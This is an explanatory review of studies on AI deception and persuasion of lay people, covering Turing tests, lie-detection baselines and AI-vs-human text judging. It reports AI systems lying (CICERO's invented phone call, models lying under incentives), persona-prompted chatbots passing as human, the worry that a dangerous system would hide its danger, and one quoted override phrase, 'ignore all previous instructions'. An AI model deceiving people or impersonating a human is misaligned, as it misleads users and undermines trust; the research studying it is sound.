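# How well AI persuades and deceives ordinary people: the experiments and what they show about skill at deception

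## What it means for an AI to mislead or persuade an ordinary person

Large language models are programs that have learned to write text by training on enormous quantities of human writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on them. Since 2025, several research groups have measured how often a chatbot passes for a human, how far it moves people's opinions, and how often it gets them to accept a falsehood. The people tested were students, paid online participants, forum users and festival visitors. Almost all were lay people, with no special training in detecting AI or deception and no tools beyond reading and asking questions.

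When a model fools ordinary people, it may have a general skill at deception that would also work on an auditor or on the engineers who test it. Another possible explanation is that ordinary people are easy to fool, in which case a much cruder program might have done nearly as well.

Which explanation is right matters for AI risk because it affects when AI systems are likely to become good at deception. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, predicted in a television interview that AI systems will be very convincing because they will have learned from every novel ever written and from Machiavelli (Fortune, 2023). Schwartz, in *AI pioneer warns that machines are better at emotional manipulation*, quotes Hinton as saying that people manipulate each other a great deal in writing, and that a program trained to predict the next word of that writing learns to do the same. Some writers on AI risk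 therefore expect AI systems to become skilled at deception well before they could do large-scale harm, so that a dangerous system would already be good at hiding that it was dangerous.

Some evidence suggests that skill at deception comes with general ability. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) cites Thilo Hagendorff, who found that the most advanced language models of the time could work out how to induce a false belief in another agent, while earlier and weaker models could not. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) objects that Hagendorff's prompts told the models what the other agent knew and gave them a goal they could reach only by deception. Hagendorff's result, then, shows that the models could solve a puzzle about deception, but not that they could fool a person who answers back.

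### Deceiving, lying, persuading and passing as human

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. They leave out beliefs and intentions because it is hard to say whether an AI system has any. Philosophers usually require more. The traditional definition, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), is that to deceive is to intentionally cause a belief that one knows or believes to be false. Experiments with lay people fit the definition of Park and colleagues better, because the experimenters record the state of the target (the person whose belief or choice the AI is trying to change), not the state of the model.

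On the traditional account, a person lies by making a statement they believe to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it. The statement is a lie even if nobody believes it, whereas deception occurs only if someone ends up with a false belief. Deception also does not require a false statement. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. Her answer is true, but it suggests that she has not seen him, when in fact she had a date with him the night before.

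Persuasion means changing someone's belief, attitude or choice by communication, whether the statements are true or false. It overlaps with deception without containing it, and a few invented cases show where the edges run:

- A chatbot sets out accurate trial results and a reader comes to think a vaccine is safe. The chatbot has persuaded the reader and deceived nobody.
- A chatbot argues that the moon landings took place in a film studio, and the reader is unmoved. The argument is false, but there has been neither persuasion nor deception, only an attempt.
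- A chatbot sets out the same accurate trial results while claiming to be a nurse. Every statement about the vaccine is true, the reader changes his or her mind, and the reader now holds a false belief about who is speaking.

An AI that passes as human deceives people only about who is speaking. Sometimes it does this by stating a falsehood. Park and colleagues describe CICERO, a program that Meta built to play the alliance game *Diplomacy* against people and trained to be largely honest. After a ten-minute outage, a player asked where it had been, and CICERO replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. But a program can also pass as human without saying anything about itself, because it writes like a person and the reader assumes it is one.

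*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) sorts the means of deception into fabrication (inventing content), omission (leaving out relevant truths) and pragmatic distortion, such as citing a real source out of context. Only fabrication produces false statements that a fact-checker could find, so counting false statements misses the other two.

It also matters who initiated the deception. In instructed deception, the experimenter tells the model to deceive, while in uninstructed deception the model starts deceiving without being told to. Shkolnikov compares an instructed model to a person reading out a misleading script. The listener may be deceived, but the strategy came from the scriptwriter.

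An AI model can lie far more often when told to than when it isn't. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash lied in 9.38% of cases in the low-trust condition when lying was merely useful, and in 87.50% when the prompt told it to lie. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, went from 53.12% to 85.94%, so it lied more than five times as often as Gemini without the instruction but about as often with it. The prompt that told the models to lie also contained a deceptive role and worked examples, so the instruction alone may not account for the whole rise.

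Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, examined the internal activity of the open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and found that spontaneous and instructed deception correspond to related but distinct patterns. The directions of the two patterns had a cosine of about 0.5, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation. Luikham also notes that much of the research covers only instructed deception. An experimenter who tells a chatbot to pose as a student, or to argue for a wrong answer, learns how well the model can do it on request, but not how often it would do so without being told.

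### What the experiments count as success

In a three-party Turing test, an interrogator chats with a human and a machine at the same time and must say which is the human. The machine's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picks it. If interrogators could not tell the two apart, we would expect a win rate near 50%, the chance level. A win rate far above 50% means that interrogators responded to a difference between the two but mistook it for a sign that the machine was the human.

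Persuasion experiments measure how far people's opinions move, so they have no chance level. Participants typically rate their agreement with a claim, say from 0 to 100, before and after reading or talking. Success is the change in the average rating, preferably compared with that of a control group that talked about something else. An average shift of 10 points can mean that everybody moved by 10 or that one person in ten moved by 100 and the rest did not move. Points on this scale are different from percentage points, which are differences between percentages. If the share of people who believe a false claim goes from 20% to 30%, it has risen by 10 percentage points, a relative increase of 50%.

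Other experimenters count how many wrong answers people accept. They need to compare this count with the errors of people who worked without an AI, since people get plenty of questions wrong unaided. A human baseline, the result that people achieve at the same task, also helps in interpreting all of these measures. For example, moving opinion by 8 points is remarkable if a human persuader manages 3, but not if they manage 9.

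Experimenters who count lies missed face a further trap. Take a judge who calls 80% of all statements lies, whatever their content. That judge catches 80% of the lies and has no ability whatever to tell lies from truths. A trusting judge who calls 20% of everything a lie has exactly as little ability and misses four times as many. To separate the ability from the leaning, researchers use a measure called sensitivity, or d' (pronounced "d prime"):

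d' = z(share of lies called lies) − z(share of truths called lies)

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Both judges above have a d' of zero because each treats lies and truths alike. For a judge with no bias toward answering "lie" or "truth", a d' of 1 corresponds to about 69% correct and a d' of 2 to about 84%.

### How well people catch human liars

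Any result about AI deception needs to be compared with how well people detect lies told by other people. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), the standard source, pooled 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged the truthfulness of statements by 4,435 others. The conditions were close to those of an ordinary person using a chatbot, since the judges did not know the speakers, had no training or aids, and had to decide on the spot. The typical message lasted 52 seconds.

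People judging whether statements were true or lies were right about 54% of the time. They correctly identified 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, and they judged about 56% of all statements to be true. This tendency to assume that people are telling the truth is called the truth bias. The mean d', a measure of how well the judges distinguished lies from truths, was very low at 0.24. Their accuracy was reliably above chance across hundreds of samples, but no sample of judges averaged above 73%.

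No small group of especially good judges raises the average, either. *Lie defectives*, a Science News article on a later analysis of individual judges by Bond and DePaulo, reports that scores clustered near 54% and that the best score, about 75%, was no higher than lucky guessing would produce.

In *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), Hartwig and Bond compare two explanations for people's low accuracy at detecting lies. People may rely on the wrong signs, or lies may give off hardly any signs. Their meta-analyses point mainly to the scarcity of signs. The same distinction between how much information a text contains and how much of it a judge uses also applies to detecting an AI.

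Later results have been close to the 54% figure. In a face-to-face game in *The Electrocortical Signature of Successful and Unsuccessful Deception*, players were right 56% of the time (59% for truths and 53% for lies), although they knew that the other player would sometimes lie. Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, had four language models make 39,200 judgments of written and transcribed statements. The models were about 54.5% accurate, in line with typical human accuracy.

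Most laboratory studies use equal numbers of lies and truths, an artificial mix that later researchers have questioned. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines Bond and DePaulo's data with this in mind. It draws on truth-default theory, which holds that people believe by default because most of what they hear is honest. Bond and DePaulo had already calculated that the same judges would be right about 60% of the time if almost nobody lied, and about 48% of the time if almost every statement were a lie.

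The baseline for comparison depends on the design of the experiment. If an AI tells the truth half the time, unaided people should get about 54% right. If it always lies, they should get about 48% right, so a result near 48% isn't evidence that the machine lies better than a person does. The baseline is looser for Turing tests, because recognising a speaker as a machine is a different task from recognising a statement as false.

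### What makes a target harder to fool

How hard it is to mislead or persuade a person depends partly on whether anyone has warned them, how much time they have, whether they are allowed to ask questions, whether they have any way to check what they are told, what training they have had, and what is at stake.

Warning people about deception mostly makes them readier to call a statement a lie. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) explain in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* that, under truth-default theory, people grow suspicious only when something strong triggers it, such as an inconsistency, a glimpse of a hidden motive or a warning from a third party. In Bond and DePaulo's data, the groups that caught more of the lies also tended to doubt more of the truths. A warned participant in an AI experiment may therefore catch more falsehoods without being any better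 at telling them from truths. The measure d' is useful because it separates that ability from a general readiness to call statements lies.

Time and the means of checking probably matter most for catching a lie, and participants in laboratory experiments usually have neither. Bond and DePaulo note that when people describe how they discovered a real lie, they rarely mention the liar's behaviour at the time. They found out days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or from someone else. A participant with five minutes and no search engine can't catch a liar in these ways.

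People who could talk with the speaker and ask questions took 65% of statements to be true, against about 56% for people who watched the speaker talk to somebody else. In controlled comparisons, they were no better at telling lies from truths. Bond and DePaulo suspect that people are reluctant to call a conversation partner a liar. All their speakers were human, so their data can't show whether this reluctance extends to a partner that might be a machine. Judges who had only a transcript told lies from truths about as well as judges who could see and hear the speaker, and better than judges who had only silent video.

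Experience on the job does not seem to help either. In 19 studies that compared police officers, judges, psychiatrists and other experts with non-experts on the same statements, the experts did no better. This casts doubt on the idea that lay people are easier to deceive than professionals. Using a specific method does help. Loconte and colleagues put accuracy at around 70% for people who use structured scoring of statements, interviewing techniques such as the strategic use of evidence, or simple rules of thumb. In the three small studies of *Does Biasing Nonverbal Information Deteriorate*, people who judged a message only by how detailed it was caught more deception than people who judged however they chose. That rule may work less well on AI, which can easily produce large amounts of invented detail.

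There is less evidence on how stakes affect people's judgment. Only about 12% of the groups of judges in Bond and DePaulo's collection had any special incentive to get the answer right. A paid online participant who believes a chatbot's falsehood has little to lose, and may reasonably put in less effort than someone about to transfer their savings.

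## Three-party Turing tests in which chatbots were chosen as the human

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. He first described it as a game between people, as *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) recounts. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and has to say which is which, while the man tries to pass as the woman. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place and tried to pass as human. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest that ran from 1991 to 2019, offered a silver medal to any program that fooled half the judges in a three-party game, but no program ever won it.

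In March 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at UC San Diego, posted a preprint in which interrogators picked a chatbot over a real person as the human in 73% of games. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), appeared in PNAS in May 2026 and adds an experiment with longer conversations.

### How the games worked

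In each game, the interrogator used a split screen to chat with another participant in one window and a program in the other. Both were supposed to convince the interrogator that they were the human. The interrogator wrote first, and each side could send one message at a time, of at most 300 characters. The program's replies were delayed according to the length of the messages, since instant answers would have revealed that it was a program. After five minutes, or sooner if they were ready, interrogators chose one of the two as the human, rated their confidence and explained their choice.

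The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates, who received course credit, and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The students' average age was 21 and the Prolific workers' was 39. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness, and nobody found out between rounds whether they had guessed right. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained. The typical conversation had only eight messages and lasted 4.2 minutes.

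Three of the programs were language models: GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. The fourth was ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows hand-written rules. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that the interrogators could tell people from programs. If GPT-4.5 won half its games, it might have written just like a person, or bored participants might have clicked at random. Random clicking would have given ELIZA about half its games too, so a low score for ELIZA rules that explanation out.

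All the language models received a basic prompt explaining that they were about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that they were human. The prompt also included the instructions given to the human players and some recent news. In some games, GPT-4.5 and Llama also received a persona prompt, which described a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

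The table gives each program's win rate. The human witnesses won the rest of the games.

| Program | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

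Interrogators in both groups clearly favored the human over ELIZA, so they were paying enough attention to notice a crude machine. Both groups chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over the human witnesses more often than chance could explain. The Prolific workers also chose Llama with the persona over the humans more often than not, while the students showed no statistically significant preference.

Every program fooled the students less often than it fooled the Prolific workers. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students could draw on shared knowledge, such as the latest slang or the lunch spots on campus. The students also asked more logic and maths questions, but that can't be the whole reason, because they were more accurate with nearly every type of question. They still mostly picked GPT-4.5 over a fellow student as the human.

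### How much the persona prompt did

GPT-4.5 won most of its games with the persona prompt and lost most of them without it. With only the basic prompt, it did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group, even though that prompt explicitly stated the goal.

One could object that Jones and Bergen fooled the interrogators themselves, since they wrote the character. They reply that every program needs instructions, including ELIZA, and that a model with no prompt would fail for the trivial reason that it would admit to being an AI. Developers could also train the same behaviour into a model, making the prompt unnecessary. Jones and Bergen concede that the models could not easily work out for themselves what would look human.

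This reply seems right about the practical danger, since anyone can paste a paragraph of instructions into a chatbot and the person at the other end will never see it. The prompt also didn't script the conversation, so the model had to improvise the introvert's answers to whatever the interrogator asked. It is harder to determine how much of the skill belongs to the model, and the win rates alone aren't enough to do so.

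Jones and Bergen also used a strong prompt, the best of five they had tried on seven models in an exploratory study. They then tested it on new participants, so the 73% is a fair measurement, but a prompt written without that search might well have scored lower.

### Why a second witness makes the test harder

In most earlier tests of language models, which had only two parties, an interrogator talked to one witness and judged whether it was a human or a machine. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), Jones and Bergen ran one of these tests as a public online game. With the best prompt, players took GPT-4 for a human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people, 22% for ELIZA and 20% for GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), they repeated the experiment under controlled conditions with 500 Prolific workers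 and five-minute chats. GPT-4 passed as human 54% of the time, GPT-3.5 50%, ELIZA 22% and real people 67%. In a later round, GPT-4o with a persona prompt reached 77%.

In a two-party test, how often interrogators take a chatbot for a human depends partly on how readily they answer "human" at all, so a score near 50% doesn't show that they were guessing. Interrogators took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, but they took real people for human 67% of the time, a statistically significant difference. The sensitivity measure d' is about 0.34 for GPT-4 against real people and about 1.2 for ELIZA. People could therefore still tell GPT-4 from a human, but barely, and about as poorly as they tell lies from truths.

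In a three-party test, the interrogator knows that exactly one witness is a machine and has to choose, so a general readiness to answer "human" doesn't affect the score. The interrogator can also compare the machine's answers with a real person's instead of with a remembered idea of how people write. If interrogators pick the machine as the human half the time, they can't tell it from the people it competed with. *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test* (Giunti, 2025) defends both the two-party and three-party formats as valid but stresses that each has its own methodological implications.

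Older models did badly when interrogators compared them directly with a human. In a small experiment that Temtsin and colleagues describe, interrogators had seven minutes and correctly identified ChatGPT-4 as the machine in nine of ten games. Temtsin and colleagues ran a larger experiment themselves at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, following Turing's description as closely as they could. The players sat in separate rooms and had no time limit. Interrogators correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games.

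They also ran Turing's original game, in which a man imitates a woman, as a human baseline. Interrogators were right in 16 of 37 games, no better than chance. Turing asked whether interrogators would be wrong as often with a machine as with the man, and they were wrong far less often with GPT-4-Turbo.

Temtsin and colleagues suspect that other researchers found models passing because their time limits were short. Five minutes divided between two witnesses leaves little time for either, and a program can use up that time with long answers. Their own interrogators took about 14 minutes on average to spot the machine, and hardly any decided within five. But their data give this explanation little support, because the length of a game did not predict whether the interrogator was right. The model and the prompt seem more likely explanations. They tested GPT-4-Turbo, which is older than GPT-4.5,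 and their prompt asked for grammatical errors but also for formal language in at most two sentences, whereas Jones and Bergen had their model play an introvert who used slang.

### Fifteen minutes instead of five

To test the effect of time directly, Jones and Bergen recruited another 205 Prolific workers, who played 396 games of fifteen minutes each. Nobody could end a game early, and the typical conversation grew from eight messages to 22. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%. Again, both language models passed, but only GPT-5's win rate was above 50% by more than chance would explain, and only just.

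The fall from 76% for GPT-4.5 to 59% for GPT-5 could come from the extra time or from the change of model. Llama's results are easier to compare because the model, prompt and recruiting website stayed the same. Its win rate fell nine percentage points from the 65% it achieved in five-minute games with Prolific workers, and ELIZA's fell about ten. Both drops could be due to chance, but they are in the direction one would expect if extra time helps interrogators. Even if it does, ten more minutes were not nearly enough to expose the models. Interrogators who exchanged more messages within the fifteen minutes were no more accurate than the others.

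Fifteen minutes is still short compared with the weeks a romance fraud can last. Jones and Bergen suggest tests of an hour or several hours, which would better show whether a model could keep up a long deception.

### What a win rate of 73% means

Interrogators correctly identified the human in only 27% of 254 games against GPT-4.5 with the persona, far below the 50% expected from guessing. They had noticed some difference between GPT-4.5 and the human players but misread it. They chose GPT-4.5 almost as consistently as they chose the human over ELIZA, which they did 77% of the time. Reversing their verdicts on GPT-4.5 would have correctly identified the human in 73% of games.

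Some of the interrogators may still have been guessing, and guesses would pick the machine about half the time. To produce 73%, at least 46% of the verdicts must then have come from interrogators who noticed a difference between the machine and the human but misread it. In that minimum case, the other 54% were guesses, half of which also went to the machine. If some interrogators read the difference correctly, the share who misread it must have been larger.

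Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, think this kind of result points to a badly run experiment. Writing about the earlier two-party test, they argue that a machine can at best be as human as a human, so interrogators should never be right less than half the time. Jones and Bergen answer that people differ in how human they seem. If both witnesses were people, one might still seem more likely to be human because of their personality or way of writing, and a machine can seem more human than a person in the same way.

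Jones and Bergen's explanation is that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how humans and AI write, and a machine can fit their idea of a human better than an actual human does. The reasons some interrogators gave for choosing ELIZA support this: it had been sarcastic, or they thought an AI would not be so rude. Although ELIZA didn't write like a person in those conversations, some interrogators judged it human because it didn't write like ChatGPT.

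Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had 36 people play a three-party game in Finnish against GPT-5.2 in May 2026. They had predicted that Finns would identify the model, because models are trained on far less Finnish than English and because spoken Finnish differs greatly from written Finnish. The final verdicts were 17 right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided.

After each question the interrogators had to choose a witness and explain the choice, so Segersven and Henttonen could see which clues misled them. Interrogators cited colloquial language 23 times, always as a sign of the human. Two of those verdicts were right, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided. In one game the interrogator chose the machine because it had left out a comma and used a spoken verb form. Verdicts based on personal details, such as memories and tastes, were right somewhat more often than wrong.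 The overall score of about half right combines these two opposite tendencies. The interrogators did pick up on differences between GPT-5.2 and a Finn, but many of them relied on colloquial language, which usually misled them.

This weakens one of Jones and Bergen's arguments. They say the persona prompt can't win a three-party game through superficial tricks of grammar and vocabulary alone, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person. But such tricks can win if interrogators judge by style. If an interrogator believes that only people write carelessly, and the human witness punctuates well, the machine may win by dropping a comma.

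The Finnish test also partly answers the objection about the persona prompt, because the persona came from GPT-5.2 rather than from the researchers. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to GPT-5.2 and asked for a prompt that would make a language model a credible imitator. The resulting prompt described a Finnish student or working adult between 18 and 35 who writes in incomplete sentences, hesitates, forgets details and is sometimes sarcastic. The researchers added only that each answer should be about as long as the human's, which took away one clue from the interrogators and may have helped the model.

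With only 36 games, the interrogators' true accuracy could be anywhere from about a third to about two thirds. The games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but the interrogators asked only about five questions each, so the experiment did not test long conversations.

### Which questions exposed the machine

Interrogators made small talk about the witness's day, job or personal details in 61% of Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They asked about knowledge or reasoning, as Turing had imagined, in only 12%. Questions about the weather and human experiences were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen point out that models are trained on many descriptions of what it feels like to be in love or to have the wind on one's face, and can easily produce similar ones.

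The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense, hit random keys, or tried to override the model's instructions with a line such as "ignore all previous instructions". Such messages may work because they are unlike the conversations the model has learned to imitate. But few interrogators tried them, and those who did may already have been better at the game, so it isn't clear that teaching these tactics would help everyone.

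Interrogators also did well when their reasons were specific. Some noticed how a witness handled questions, for instance by always asking one back. Others judged a witness human because it didn't know something that any AI would know. More often, interrogators cited writing style, the flow of the conversation or a gut feeling.

The questions that help people spot a chatbot may change quickly. In the two-party test of 2024, interrogators who asked about human experiences were right 75% of the time, one of the better results in that study. In the three-party games, such questions barely helped. The comparison is rough because the formats differ, but better models would also make these questions less useful.

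In the three-party studies, self-reported knowledge of language models, frequent chatbot use and age did not consistently predict accuracy. The 2024 test had also found no benefit from knowledge, though younger people did better in it. The exception was the public game of 2023, in which people who knew more about language models, or who had played more often, were better at catching them. Segersven and Henttonen's results suggest that general knowledge might not help because people need a current idea of what the models can do. Someone who learned two years ago that chatbots write stiffly would then be worse off than someone with no theory.

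Jones and Bergen have published the transcripts. In *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), researchers had language models act as judges for 557 pairs of the conversations.

### Paying interrogators to be right

Jones and Bergen did not pay interrogators extra for correct verdicts or human witnesses extra for being convincing. Both omissions favour the machine, because an interrogator with nothing at stake may settle for small talk, and a bored human witness who gives minimal answers for five minutes is easy to beat.

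Rahimov and colleagues criticise the design on this ground and several others. There was no quiz to check that participants understood the rules. The same people played interrogator and witness in turn, which could confuse them. They also met a different program in each round and got no feedback, so someone who had caught one machine might expect the next to behave the same way. Rahimov and colleagues also regard it as a warning sign that interrogators chose ELIZA as the human almost a quarter of the time.

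They proposed a stricter test and tried it on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. In the simple version, participants chatted with one partner for two minutes and received a flat 50 cents. In the stricter version, the interrogator took a quiz on the rules, then chatted with a human and a machine side by side for five minutes. The interrogator and the human witness each received another 50 cents if the interrogator correctly told them apart, so both had an incentive to expose the machine. Both versions used Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model.

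When the model was prompted to act like a person, interrogators' accuracy rose from 44% in the simple version (18 of 41) to 71% in the stricter one (22 of 31). Without that prompt, it rose from 68% to 93%. The stricter test is clearly harder for a machine, but it added a second chat window, extra time, a quiz and a bonus all at once, so we can't tell which of them made it harder. Also, the partner in the simple version was always a machine, so anyone inclined to answer "human" was bound to be wrong. A more serious limitation is the model, Llama 3.2 1B, which has about one four-hundredth as many parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) as the Llama that Jones and Bergen used. Even so, interrogators in the stricter test chose it as the human 29% of the time when it was prompted to act like a person. It is still unknown how GPT-4.5 or any newer model would do against interrogators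 offered a bonus.

Rahimov and colleagues would go further, with longer conversations, interrogators experienced in detecting language models, and access to the internet and other AIs during the game. Jones and Bergen also suggest paying for accuracy, letting people practise with feedback, and recruiting experts in AI or psychology to find out whether anyone can reliably tell people from models.

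None of the text experiments described here used expert interrogators. Temtsin and colleagues deliberately excluded people from computer science and philosophy, because Turing had said in 1952 that the interrogator should not be an expert on machines. That makes sense for running Turing's test and for studying whether strangers online can be fooled, but the results don't show whether trained people would be fooled. The lack of a link between self-reported knowledge and accuracy doesn't settle this, because a student who feels well informed about chatbots is still a lay person.

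### Groups, voices and particular people

Other researchers have since changed the format of the test. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models talked in mixed groups where everyone both judged and was judged. The people still sometimes took models for humans, and made some unexpected mistakes.

People detect machines more easily in speech than in text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which tested spoken dialogues, human judges correctly judged about 84% of the dialogues that involved a voice system and about 70% of those between two people.

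Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, made the task harder by asking a machine to pass as one particular person. They built a system from ten years of one author's private messages and had 20 of that author's friends and colleagues act as interrogators. When the system competed with a friend imitating the author, the interrogators took the system for the author in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed with the real author, they picked the author in 13 of 20 rounds. Neither result differs reliably from chance, and with so few rounds only a very large difference could have been detected.

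## Human and AI judges reading the same answers

A judge may fail to tell a chatbot from a person for two reasons. The chatbot may write so much like a person that its text contains no trace of its source, and then no judge could do better than guess. Or the text may contain plenty of traces that the judge overlooks or misreads, and then a better judge would succeed. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) call the first a failure of encoding and the second a failure of readout. Encoding is how much information about its source a text contains, and readout is how much of that information a judge uses.

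A Turing test records only the judges' verdicts, so it can't separate how humanlike the text is from how well the judges detect AI, unless the result is as lopsided as GPT-4.5's 73% win rate. Otherwise, separating them requires measuring the text itself as well as the judges.

### Two answers to the same story

Zhao and colleagues used answers to Strange Stories, a psychological test of how well people understand what others think and intend. Each item is a short scene with an element such as a deception, an ironic remark or a misunderstanding, followed by an open question about a character. For example, a child might thank a grandmother for a disappointing present, and the question would be why the child did so.

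For the first series of experiments, the researchers took answers to eight stories from an earlier study of 50 people and GPT-4. For the second, they collected new answers from 53 people and GPT-5. They kept only answers that earned full marks, so that no judge could identify the source from a failure to understand the story. This left 119 pairs of one human answer and one GPT-4 answer, and 120 pairs with GPT-5. The models were not told to imitate a person when they answered.

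The human judges were 3,824 Prolific workers, who each read the story and then one pair of answers. Half had to say which answer came from the human, and half which came from the AI. All of them rated their confidence and explained their choice. GPT-4 and GPT-5 each judged the pairs that contained its own answers, with the same instructions and the same number of judgments as the people.

### How much the text revealed

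To measure encoding, Zhao and colleagues scored every answer on 12 features, including its length, typos, punctuation, level of detail and needless repetition. They fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that learns a weight for each feature. For each pair, the model multiplies the difference between the two answers on each feature by that feature's weight, adds up the results and converts the total into the probability that the human's answer came first. The model identified the human's answer in 98.3% of the GPT-4 pairs and 92.5% of the GPT-5 pairs, although it had no access to what the answers meant.

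GPT-4's answers stood out mainly because they were longer than the human ones, though they also had more repetition and fewer typos. GPT-5's answers were not reliably longer, but they had denser punctuation, and typos and repetition still helped to distinguish them from human answers. GPT-5 therefore wrote more like a person than GPT-4 did, but its answers were still clearly different from human ones.

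People used these signs much less. The table gives each judge's sensitivity (d'), with the approximate percentage of correct answers in brackets.

| Judge and question | GPT-4 pairs | GPT-5 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| People asked to find the AI | 1.36 (75%) | 0.77 (65%) |
| People asked to find the human | 1.10 (71%) | 0.27 (55%) |
| GPT asked to find the AI | 0.79 (62%) | 2.09 (85%) |
| GPT asked to find the human | −1.11 (30%) | 2.01 (84%) |

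The percentages depend on how the researchers calculated d'. They counted a hit when the judge correctly chose the first of two answers and a false alarm when the judge wrongly chose it, then subtracted z(false alarms) from z(hits). For a judge who favours neither position, the share of correct choices is Φ(d'/2), where Φ, the inverse of z, turns a distance on the bell curve back into a percentage. A d' of 1.36 thus gives Φ(0.68), or 75%. GPT-4 strongly favoured the first answer, and the table's percentages for GPT-4 are adjusted for that.

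Many researchers also divide d' by the square root of two when judges see both options, because comparing two texts is easier than judging one alone. Zhao and colleagues did not, but doing so would lower people's d' from 0.27 to 0.19, slightly below the 0.24 that Bond and DePaulo found for people judging whether single statements were lies.

GPT-5's true accuracy was probably higher than 85%. The researchers calculated d' separately for each pair, from only four judgments in each order, and applied a correction that keeps perfect scores from becoming infinite. This limited d' to about 2.56, even for a pair that every judge got right. With that maximum, an average of 2.09 suggests that GPT-5 was right about 90% of the time, close to the statistical model's 92.5%.

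### Why people missed the signs

The statistical model had an advantage over the human judges because it learned its weights from pairs with known sources, while each person judged one pair and received no examples. But 92.5% is still a fair standard for people, because GPT-5 came close to it on the same pairs without labelled examples. The people's poor results on GPT-5 are therefore mostly due to a failure to use information that was in the answers.

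Zhao and colleagues also fitted models that predicted each judge's choices from the 12 features, to see which features the judges relied on. With GPT-4, people mostly treated the longer answer as the machine's, which worked well. With GPT-5, they still gave length substantial weight, although it was no longer a useful sign, and made little use of punctuation and typos. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people were applying rules of thumb suited to older chatbots.

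Human judges who used chatbots at least a few times a week were better at finding GPT-5's answer. They correctly treated dense punctuation as a sign of the machine and typos as a sign of the human. They had no advantage when asked to find the human's answer instead, or when the machine was GPT-4, whichever answer they were asked to find.

People also did better when asked to find the AI than when asked to find the human, even though identifying one also identifies the other. They may have a clearer idea of how a chatbot writes than of how a person does. Jones and Bergen asked their interrogators to pick the human, which may have made the task harder.

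GPT-4 was a poor judge. It tended to choose the longer answer whether it was asked to find the AI or the human, so it did somewhat better than chance at finding the AI and far worse at finding the human. GPT-5 used the informative features in the right direction for both questions, but its explanations were less reliable than its choices. For example, it named greater detail and readability as signs of AI, although its choices had treated them as signs of a human. People's explanations matched their choices better.

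Since GPT-5 judged only its own writing, it might have succeeded by recognising itself. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this on a larger scale in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, having 15 models judge 1,000 human texts and 15,000 AI texts, 1,000 from each of the same models. Models from 2023 and early 2024 were right 52% of the time on average, those from 2024–25 60.5%, and those from 2026 93.7%. Four models recognised their own writing significantly better than that of other models from the same generation, but three did significantly worse. The gains seem to come mainly from better reading, since accuracy depended much more on when the judge was released than on when the writer was.

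The oldest AI judges labeled nearly every text as human, while the middle group wrongly labeled over a third of the human texts as AI. The newest judges rarely mislabeled human texts, but they missed 13.4% of the texts from the newest models, about twice the share they missed from older models.

### Rules of thumb that mislead readers

Researchers had found before ChatGPT that people misread the signs of AI writing. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) reports six experiments in which 4,600 people read self-descriptions like those in job applications, dating profiles and Airbnb listings. Real people had written some of them, and language models that the researchers had trained for the purpose had generated the rest. In the three main experiments, participants correctly judged whether a description was human or AI-written 50 to 52% of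 the time. Paying them for accuracy didn't help, and neither did telling them after each judgment whether they had been right.

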